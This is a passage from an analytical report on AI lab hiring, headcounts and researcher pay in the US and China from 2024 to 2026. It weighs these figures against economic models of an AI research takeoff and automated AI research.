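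Tadepalli's model requires both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labor. If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's, OpenAI's 5.7 agent workdays would make AI labor 5.7 times human labor. With σ at 0.61 and AI able to do 26 percent of tasks, research capacity would be twice its level without AI, and an extra researcher would add 1.9 times as much as before. At 46 percent, these multiples would be 3.4 and 2.7. The value of an extra researcher would peak at about 58 percent, so at the labs it would still be rising as AI became able to do more tasks. These estimates are rough because they combine data from two companies and an hour of agent time may be worth much less than an hour of a person's.

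The labs have not reached the AI Futures Model's Automated Coder, since agents that fail at three-quarters of the tasks in one important kind of coding could not replace a whole engineering staff. But progress looks fast compared with *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers a twofold speed-up several months ahead of that scenario. The scenario's multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress. If algorithms normally account for half of all progress, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up means algorithmic progress is about 2.4 times as fast as normal, which is between the scenario's multipliers of 1.5 for early 2026 and 3 for January 2027.

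The labs have also not reached the full automation that Forethought's models start from. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR understands AI cannot yet make major, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggest AI could do so soon, and METR found no bottleneck holding back the company's progress.

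## Hiring at AI labs from 2024 to 2026, set against the predictions

Anthropic and OpenAI kept adding people almost as fast as before while AI was taking over more of their research. The firmest figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. Citing the filing, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. That is growth of about 2.7-fold a year.

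Only press reports are available for OpenAI. Fortune (2026), citing a Financial Times story based on two unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gives earlier figures for both companies, apparently from late 2023.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 |
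| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 |
| End of 2024 | 940 | |
| March 2026 | | 4,500 |
| September 2026 | 5,300 | |
| End of 2026 (planned) | | 8,000 |

OpenAI's headcount grew about 2.2-fold a year between late 2023 and March 2026, and its plan implied nearly the same pace for the rest of 2026. Anthropic's headcount tripled in 2024 and then grew at a slightly slower rate, but the number of people it added each year rose from about 640 to about 2,500. Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for an industry slowdown in September 2026. He was referring to the scaling of AI, not hiring.

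These totals cover all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. Counts of researchers are much rougher. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites August 2026 figures from People in AI, a firm that analyzes LinkedIn profiles. Anthropic's research staff had grown about 150 percent in twelve months, and nearly three-quarters of them had joined in that time. Meta had hired 778 research scientists and lost 785. Those who left were about 19 percent of its research scientists, the highest rate among four frontier labs. This implies that Meta had roughly 4,100 research scientists.

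People in AI identifies researchers by keywords in what people write about themselves, so its figures are better evidence of direction than of size. Taken literally, the Anthropic figures mean that about a third of the researchers who were there a year earlier had left or changed roles, which seems high. For Google DeepMind and xAI, the evidence here is limited to job openings and a few reported departures.

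The forecasts also depend on who is counted as a researcher. Tadepalli estimated efficiency returns of 1.07 with staff growing 2.4-fold a year, and returns must exceed 1 for a software intelligence explosion. The estimate would be 1.00 with the 2.5-fold growth of Anthropic's research staff, and 0.93 with the growth of its whole workforce. Counting salespeople as researchers would therefore be enough to change the forecast, although one company's recent hiring can't replace an industry estimate covering several years.

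### Why research can be a small share of openings

Job postings distinguish research from other work, though they show vacancies rather than staff. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analyzed the labs' openings for Epoch AI in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs had become the largest category of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

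| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of the above) | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | Not given | 12% | Not given | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson don't give research's share a year earlier. It probably fell, since sales' share rose 14 percentage points at Anthropic and 10 at OpenAI, but other departments' shares could have fallen instead.

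A lab's research staff can grow even if the share of researchers falls. Suppose a lab grows from 1,000 people to 2,700 in a year, as fast as Anthropic did, and nobody leaves. If 12 percent of the 1,700 new employees are researchers, the lab gains 204 researchers. How much difference they make depends on how many researchers it already had.

| Researchers at the start | Researchers at the end | Growth | Share of staff at the end |
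|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 344 | 2.5 times | 13% |
| 250 | 454 | 1.8 times | 17% |
| 400 | 604 | 1.5 times | 22% |

In all three cases, the company employs many more researchers, but they make up a smaller share of its staff. The first case also matches the growth that People in AI found at Anthropic. If researchers initially made up much more than 14 percent of Anthropic's staff, the company must have recruited more of them than its job openings suggest.

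Job listings may not show how many people a lab hires. Denain and Hutcheson caution that one listing for a research engineer could lead to one hire, ten or none, and that labs probably recruit their best-known researchers without advertising. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), from an anonymous job-board tracker, lists an OpenAI opening for an alignment researcher that had been up for two years as of August, and one for a researcher in robustness and safety training that had been up for more than three. FirstIn attributes this to the difficulty of filling such jobs, but the listings could equally be standing advertisements through which OpenAI has hired many people.

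Denain and Hutcheson found 21 openings for OpenAI's chip project, about 3 percent of the total, so OpenAI had about 700 openings, of which about 50 were in research. If it filled its 3,500 planned new positions in the same proportions, it would gain only about 245 researchers.

### Experienced recruits and frequent moves

Anthropic mostly hires experienced researchers. According to 宁明亮Seerning, its researchers averaged 12 to 16 years of professional experience. Their median time at the company was 0.8 years in August 2026, mainly because many of them had joined recently.

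Some recruits were among the best-known people in the field. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes several senior people joining Anthropic that year. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined in May. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic in June, and two AlphaFold colleagues followed. Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of xAI, also joined. The economist Chad Jones, whose 1995 growth equation underlies most takeoff models, joined while on leave from Stanford, to study AI's effect on growth rather than to build AI.

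Other researchers moved more than once. Luke Metz went from the startup Thinking Machines back to OpenAI early in 2026 and had left for Meta by August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Much of the competition for senior people moves them between labs without increasing the total number of researchers, which helps explain how Meta could hire 778 research scientists and end up with fewer than before.

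A lab that expected AI to replace researchers soon would prefer people who can contribute immediately. Anthropic's hiring fits this, but it isn't strong evidence that such an expectation drives the hiring. There is no earlier figure for experience, so it is unclear whether the preference has grown. A company that more than doubles every year has little time to train beginners, whatever it expects from AI. News reports also overstate the share of senior hires because they rarely cover new graduates joining.

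However, Chinese headhunters describe fierce competition for new PhDs from top universities, according to 宁明亮Seerning, although the companies haven't confirmed the offers. If that is right, at least some AI employers still think beginners are worth the investment.

### Hiring people to automate research

A lab that wants to automate research first needs people to build the automation. The best-known hire of this kind is Lilian Weng, who led safety research at OpenAI until 2024 and then co-founded Thinking Machines. Constantin (2026) reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* that she stepped down from the startup in July 2026, citing stress and illness, and rejoined OpenAI within days to work on recursive self-improvement.

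虎嗅网's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026) describes Weng's team at OpenAI as a senior team that supports several kinds of internal research, including recursive self-improvement. 凤凰网's *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026) describes the team as focused on recursive self-improvement, and connects the appointment to a blog post Weng had published earlier that month. In the post, she argued that AI can begin to improve itself through the software around a model, which handles planning, workflow and memory, before it changes the model's own weights.

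OpenAI plans to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic has similar ambitions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core business plan in the company's prospectus amounts to "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic warns investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Less prominent jobs have the same purpose. In March, Anthropic was hiring for one team that builds practice environments for training AI and another that builds very realistic settings for long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers to train AI with simulators and self-play. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a lack of training tasks might keep a superhuman coder from doing research, and these teams could help supply those tasks. There are no counts of the people doing this work, so nobody can say whether it is a growing part of research.

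### Predictions about headcount

Davidson's model treats human research as a growing input and assumes that software research worldwide grows 20 to 25 percent a year. This is consistent with Tadepalli's figure of 23 percent for research and engineering staff across the sector, although growth at the leading labs has been far faster. Because the model assumes this growth rather than explaining it, the match is little evidence that the rest of the model is right.

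In METR's simple model, the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029. Anthropic has exceeded that pace and OpenAI's total staff has roughly kept to it, while Meta's count of research scientists hasn't grown. The assumed rate therefore fits the two labs with the best data but may be too high for the industry.

If human-only tasks are a partial bottleneck, as in Tadepalli's model, automation should still be raising demand for researchers at today's labs. The rapid growth of Anthropic's research staff fits that prediction.

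Revenue growth is enough to explain the same hiring without automation. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and that annual revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. A company growing that fast would hire under almost any model. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) explicitly ties OpenAI's hiring plan to a push to sell to businesses, where the company had been losing customers to Anthropic. The plan included specialists to help businesses use OpenAI's tools.

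Revenue explains the growth in sales staff better than the growth in research staff, though a lab with more money can afford more researchers, and investors may reward it for hiring them. The headcounts are evidence that automation had not yet reduced the labs' overall need for people, but none of the main takeoff models implied that it would have done so by 2026.

OpenAI may soon provide a better test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had not grown for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its projections. In December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue. OpenAI should now recruit fewer researchers if revenue drives research hiring, but it should protect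 research hiring and cut elsewhere if researchers have become more valuable because they do what AI can't. The test won't be perfect, because a lab short of money may be unable to hire researchers it wants.

If compute is a tight constraint, headcount should grow with the stock of chips before takeoff. Both have grown, but that also fits every other model in which labs expand. The more distinctive prediction can't be tested while labs keep buying chips. Forethought's models begin with full automation, so current headcounts can't test them.

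If talent is heavy-tailed, the number of researchers at a lab should matter less than who they are. Meta replaced close to a fifth of its research scientists during the year, which is compatible with this, since a lab might do that deliberately to get better ones. But Meta might also have failed to keep the people it had. We can't tell which happened without a measure of the quality of those who left and those who joined.

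Employers' expectations are even harder to infer from headcount. Someone who joined OpenAI at the end of 2026 would have about 15 months before the target date for an automated researcher. The plan to nearly double the staff could still be consistent with that target, because most of the new jobs are outside research, and a lab trying to automate research quickly could gain a great deal from an experienced researcher even in 15 months.

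### Predictions about the mix of roles

The clearest change in the labs' openings is the shift toward sales and customer support, which none of the takeoff models predicts because they leave those jobs out. The obvious explanation is that these jobs bring in revenue, but the shift also suggests that customers still need people to help them use AI, even when they buy it from the companies that know it best.

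The models that treat people as a bottleneck predict that researchers will shift toward tasks AI can't do, such as choosing problems and judging results. Public hiring data can't test this prediction, because a job ad for a researcher looks much the same whether the person will write code or review an agent's code, and existing staff can change tasks without anyone being hired.

The AI Futures Model predicts that labs will stop needing engineers before they stop needing researchers. The labs are still hiring engineers. In March, OpenAI had 10 product and engineering openings for its coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic had 5 such openings for Claude Code. Most of the openings in OpenAI's chip project were also engineering jobs. This is consistent with the model, because AI hasn't reached the Automated Coder milestone. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to hiring, since Anthropic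 was adding employees faster than ever while Claude wrote most of the company's code.

Neither the prospectus figures nor the postings study tracks engineers and researchers separately over time. The March study gives a single share for research and doesn't report how many research jobs are mainly engineering.

Job titles may be misleading evidence about the prediction that researchers become managers of AI. 凤凰网 reports a count by Claude of eight former chief technology officers of billion-dollar startups who had joined Anthropic, seven of them as ordinary technical staff rather than managers. But if Anthropic's researchers direct agents as OpenAI's do, an employee with no human subordinates may be supervising several AI workers. The increase in agent use at OpenAI is better evidence for this prediction than anything in the hiring data.

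*AI 2027* gives its fictional lab about 3,000 employees in early 2026, compared with OpenAI's 4,500 in March. In the scenario, hiring of new programmers doesn't nearly stop until July 2027, so the labs' current hiring doesn't contradict it. The scenario does predict turmoil for junior software engineers by late 2026, but across the whole job market, not just at AI labs.

The evidence on whether AI is reducing employment is mixed. The AI Daily Brief's *AI Companies Are Hiring More* (2026) reports that US technology and finance companies lost an average of 28,000 jobs a month in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI's chief economist said in the same period that employment of software developers hadn't shrunk as much as people expected. The payments company Ramp used payroll records from Revelio Labs to study about 21,000 US businesses. It found that heavy users of AI had increased their staff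 by 10 percent over two years and their entry-level staff by 12 percent, while light users had barely grown.

Ramp's economist warned that fast-growing firms may buy more AI. The study matched similar firms to account for this and found that the extra growth began only 6 to 12 months after adoption, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The job losses fit the scenario's picture of a difficult market, but the study covers all entry-level workers and none of these figures isolates junior programmers, so they can't confirm the scenario's more specific prediction.

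## Pay of AI researchers from 2024 to 2026, set against the predictions

Pay data can distinguish between some models that headcount data can't. A general bottleneck in research labor should raise pay for most researchers, whereas a heavy-tailed distribution of talent or automated coding should raise it mainly for those at the top. From 2024 to 2026, pay rose at every level for which there are comparable figures. But most of those figures come from recruiters and press reports, and much of American researchers' wealth comes from shares that gained value after the researchers received them.

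### Meta's offers and their aftermath

In July 2025, press reports claimed that Meta was offering researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million to join its new superintelligence lab. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that Meta was making offers. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed the offers but called them fairly cheap compared with the value that AI companies create. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of compensation.

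A $100 million signing bonus is immediate, while a $100 million package might consist mostly of stock that vests over four years, which comes to $25 million a year. In the AI Futures Model, one top researcher raises the average research taste of a staff of 1,000 by 0.2 percent. Even if the recruit directs only their own work, that gain can justify $25 million a year at a lab that spends $12.5 billion a year on research compute, since 0.2 percent of that spending is $25 million.

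A $1 billion package over four years is harder to justify this way, because the lab would have to be spending $125 billion a year on research compute. It makes sense only if the recruit also improves many other people's choices, or if the lab has reasons to pay other than research output. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports that a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left in September 2026, after only a year. People who leave early usually forfeit unvested stock, so an offer's headline value can be much more than the researcher earns.

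Offers on this scale probably went to very few people. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson suggests that only "double digits" of top human researchers may be driving the biggest innovations. The pay of such a small group is weak evidence of what other researchers earn.

### Stock grants at OpenAI and Anthropic

Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees in 2025. That comes to about $6 billion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, this compensation equaled 46 percent of OpenAI's revenue. The average for 18 large technology companies before they went public was about 6 percent.

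Anthropic's prospectus separates stock from other pay. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that the company spent $1.7 billion on 5,300 employees in the third quarter of 2026, including $1.1 billion in stock. Over a full year, that would be about $830,000 per employee in stock and $450,000 in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. These averages, like OpenAI's, include salespeople and lawyers. They are also based on headcount at the end of a quarter in which the company was growing fast, so the true cost per person was somewhat higher.

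Employees' wealth is a much worse measure of what Anthropic chose to pay them. Fore (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* that employees held $232 billion of stock at the offer price in November, or about $44 million each, and that at least 400 early hires held $100 million or more. If the total includes the seven founders' stakes of about $19.9 billion each, the average for everyone else is closer to $18 million.

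Most of that wealth came from the rising share price. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives the company's valuation as $61.5 billion in March 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $1.5 trillion at the public offering, a 24-fold increase in 20 months. A $1 million grant from March 2025 would have been worth about $16 million at the offering, even if new shares had diluted it by a third. Under accounting rules, companies generally value a stock grant on the day they make it, so the $1.1 billion expense leaves out these later gains. The expense better measures what Anthropic thought it had to pay, although a recruit who expects the shares to rise may accept a smaller grant.

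### Pay by level in China

Chinese reports distinguish more clearly between groups of researchers. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a September 2026 article from the technology outlet 36Kr, describes five levels at the leading companies.

| Group | Reported pay | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the field | More than 100 million yuan a year | A few in each company's model team |
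| Well-known specialists | More than 10 million yuan a year | 10 to 20 at each large company |
| Top new graduates | 5 million yuan a year or more | Several dozen at each company |
| Ordinary algorithm researchers | 2 to 3 million yuan a year | The largest group |
| Doctoral interns on core projects | 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day | Not given |

A researcher at a large company told 36Kr that an ordinary colleague would now expect at least 2 million yuan (about $280,000 at 7.2 yuan to the dollar), compared with at least 1 million a year earlier. The few at the top earn more than $14 million at the same exchange rate.

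These are pay rates at a small number of rich companies. Algorithm researchers earned an average of 74,441 yuan a month in the first four months of 2026, according to data from Maimai, a professional networking site, cited in a June 2026 article on 虎嗅网. Over twelve months, that is about 890,000 yuan, less than half of 36Kr's figure. AI scientists and team leaders averaged 132,796 yuan a month. Maimai's figures probably cover more employers and leave out most equity.

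The Chinese packages also mix cash and equity. A doctoral graduate who joined ByteDance told 36Kr that a package of 6 million yuan included options, bonuses and "Doubao shares", which ByteDance grants only to employees in its AI business. The 6 million figure also appears in the headline of 中国新闻周刊's *等不及毕业了！年薪600万抢人* (2026). Headhunters cited by 宁明亮Seerning put the top offers to the most sought-after new PhDs at 9 million yuan, but the companies haven't confirmed that figure.

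Advertised pay varies just as widely. The robot maker UBTech offered up to 124 million yuan a year for a chief scientist, according to 虎嗅网. Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) reports that the highest monthly salaries for AI researchers in Israel reached 90,000 shekels before tax, plus stock options.

Top Chinese packages kept growing in 2026. ByteDance hired Zhou Chang from Alibaba in late 2024 for more than 10 million yuan a year. In April 2026, media reports put Guo Daya's package at ByteDance above 100 million yuan. In November, ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reported that packages for elite specialists had reached 20 million yuan. That figure covers more people than the handful who earn 100 million yuan, so it doesn't necessarily mean pay had fallen.

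### Rising at every level

The table puts the most comparable figures in order.

| Year | Most sought-after | Ordinary staff | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | China: over 10 million yuan | No comparable figure | China: doctoral interns average 10,000 yuan a month |
| 2025 | Meta: up to $100 million in total (disputed), one package reportedly above $1 billion | China: over 1 million yuan. OpenAI: $1.5 million of stock, averaged over all staff | No comparable figure |
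| 2026 | China: over 100 million yuan | China: over 2 million yuan. Anthropic: $1.3 million of cash and stock, averaged over all staff | China: interns 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, top graduates 5 million yuan a year or more |

In China, ordinary researchers' pay doubled in one year, while pay for top researchers and interns rose about tenfold in two years. The figures exaggerate the increase for interns, because the earlier one is an average and the later one covers core projects at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Still, these increases fit a general shortage of researchers better than a shortage of top researchers alone. The especially large increase at the top suggests that talent is also heavy-tailed.

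The doubling is also about as large as a bottleneck would produce. By Tadepalli's formula, an extra researcher is worth roughly two to three times as much at the labs' present levels of automation as without AI. But more chips could explain much of the increase without any automation. 宁明亮Seerning reports that capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was 176 percent higher than a year earlier at Tencent and 75 percent higher at Alibaba. If research compute grew as fast and staff didn't grow, a researcher's marginal product would rise by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 in the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, and by 1.5 to 1.9 with an elasticity of 0.7. These figures are only a rough guide, because much of the spending is on chips that serve customers.

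The American averages can't show whether pay became more unequal. But OpenAI did single out members of its research and engineering teams for one-time bonuses in August 2025, some worth several million dollars, according to CTech. The bonuses went to engineers as well as researchers, so OpenAI was not yet acting as if it could soon do without coding skill.

Anthropic shows that unequal talent needn't lead to very unequal pay. One of its founders publicly refused to match Meta's offers, yet its research staff grew rapidly. Gerut (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that the founders are paid under a policy of internal parity. The rapid rise in the value of Anthropic's shares may have made this pay restraint easier to sustain.

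High pay at the top may also reward knowledge of other companies' methods, in addition to research taste. The 36Kr article describes companies buying "recipes", meaning a recruit's knowledge of which model sizes, data mixes and training methods worked elsewhere. One headhunter estimated that only 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training effort. A full experiment there can cost tens of millions of yuan, so a recruit who prevents one mistake may save the company several times their salary. But a recipe loses its value as it spreads, and some candidates reveal theirs during interviews. None of the main takeoff models represents this kind of knowledge, and pay for it could fall even if AI never learned to do research.

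### Has any group's pay begun to fall?

There is no clear case of falling pay among researchers. People who build simple applications on top of existing models are the most likely to have seen their pay fall. According to a September 2026 commentary on 虎嗅网, pay is rising for those who have run large training efforts and for engineers who install AI at customers' businesses, while standard tools reduce the pay premium for writing prompts, connecting models to documents and assembling basic agents. The commentary explicitly distinguishes this from a general fall in wages, and it includes no pay figures for the people who build these applications.

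Evidence on programmers is mixed. The June article on 虎嗅网 predicts that they will move from large technology companies to smaller firms and traditional industries as coding becomes a cheaper, more general trade. But in the United States, the AI startup Serval was offering engineers a $30,000 signing bonus and a $10,000 vacation while trying to fill 100 engineering jobs, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026). This is only one startup, but its offer is consistent with the AI Futures Model, in which engineers don't lose their value until AI can do all the coding.

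Anthropic's average cost per employee may have fallen. The company spent $4.8 billion on staff in the first nine months of 2026, $3.1 billion of it in the first half. If its headcount grew steadily, the annual cost per person dropped from about $1.9 million in the first half to about $1.5 million in the third quarter. This probably doesn't mean that researchers got a pay cut, since Anthropic was hiring many salespeople and the first half may include unusual stock expenses, such as those from an employee share sale.

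The *AI 2027* scenario predicts that people who can manage teams of AIs will earn a great deal by late 2026. Rising demand for engineers who deploy AI in businesses is consistent with this, but no pay series separates people who manage AI from other technical staff.

### Vesting and retention terms

A lab that expects human skills to lose their value soon should avoid long commitments, and its recruits should want their money early. Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee* reports one change that fits this. OpenAI scrapped the six-month wait before new employees' equity begins to vest, so someone it needed for only a few months would now leave with some stock. But the change also makes joining less risky, which would be a sufficient reason for it while Meta is bidding for the same people.

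OpenAI told investors that its stock compensation would rise by about $3 billion a year, from $6 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2030. It evidently doesn't expect the automated AI researcher it plans for 2028 to reduce its total spending on employees. The projection covers all staff, however, so the share that goes to research could still fall.

Other terms are meant to keep employees from leaving. 宁明亮Seerning notes that top researchers' contracts often last four years and that recruits must repay part of some large signing bonuses if they leave early. According to 36Kr, ByteDance increased its bonus budget by 35 percent at the end of 2025 and raised the pay limits for every grade. It has since set a price for Doubao shares, offered to buy them back, and let employees take more of their pay in them. An employer that expected to need researchers for only a year would have little reason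 to do this.

Some Chinese companies pay recruits extra to start quickly. One gives a bonus of three months' pay to recruits who start within a week, two months' pay to those who start within two weeks, and nothing after three. According to 36Kr, the deadline gives recruits less time to use one offer to negotiate another. The bonus could also mean that the company thinks researchers' time is about to lose its value, but 36Kr's explanation is simpler.

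If companies expected human research skills to lose their value soon, pay for new researchers should be the first to fall. The best evidence against that expectation is that leading Chinese companies are paying some new graduates more than experienced researchers. However, these graduates are a few dozen exceptional people at each company, and some may be productive enough from their first day to justify their pay even if their skills soon lose value.

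Equity complicates all these readings because it partly insures researchers against automation. If a lab automates its research, its employees may lose their jobs, but their shares should gain value. When Anthropic let staff sell shares in the spring of 2026, many preferred to keep them, according to 宁明亮Seerning. At the public offering, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and another 35 percent after the company reported its 2026 earnings. Such limits protect the share price and are weak evidence of how long Anthropic expects to need people.

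### Race pressure and cheap capital

A company in a race may pay a researcher more than that person adds to its own research, because hiring them also hurts a rival. 宁明亮Seerning argues that companies set top pay by how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person instead. An employee of a large Chinese company told 36Kr about an extreme case, in which the company identified a rival's ten most important people and tried to recruit each of them. If someone refused, the company encouraged them to found a startup and offered to help find investors, which would weaken the rival but add nothing to the company's own research.

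Competition between AI companies can also raise ordinary researchers' pay. ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability in some core areas so that work can continue if a competitor hires one away. In a takeoff model with a parallel-labor penalty, the second team would add little to research progress. It may still be worth its full cost as a backup, and employing it leaves fewer researchers for other companies to hire.

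Cheap capital makes high pay for researchers easy to fund. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its prospectus and still had $131 billion. Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion in the third quarter. Doubling every employee's cash pay would have added about $600 million, or 5 percent of what the company spent on compute and people combined, so even a large overpayment for researchers would hardly affect the budget.

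Anthropic can now support its pay from its own revenue. Its staff costs fell from more than twice its revenue in 2023 to about 15 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, its stock compensation was about 6.5 percent of revenue, close to the historical norm for technology companies. OpenAI's stock compensation, at 46 percent of revenue in 2025, depended much more on investors' willingness to value its shares highly.

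Some of the other companies hiring researchers are running short of cash. The four largest cloud companies planned more than $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, and technology companies were borrowing about 70 percent more than a year earlier. ChinaTechNews reports that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy spending on pre-training. If lenders pull back and researchers' pay falls across the industry, automation may not be the cause. A fall in pay at labs that still have plenty of money and keep buying chips would be much better evidence that AI has made researchers less valuable.
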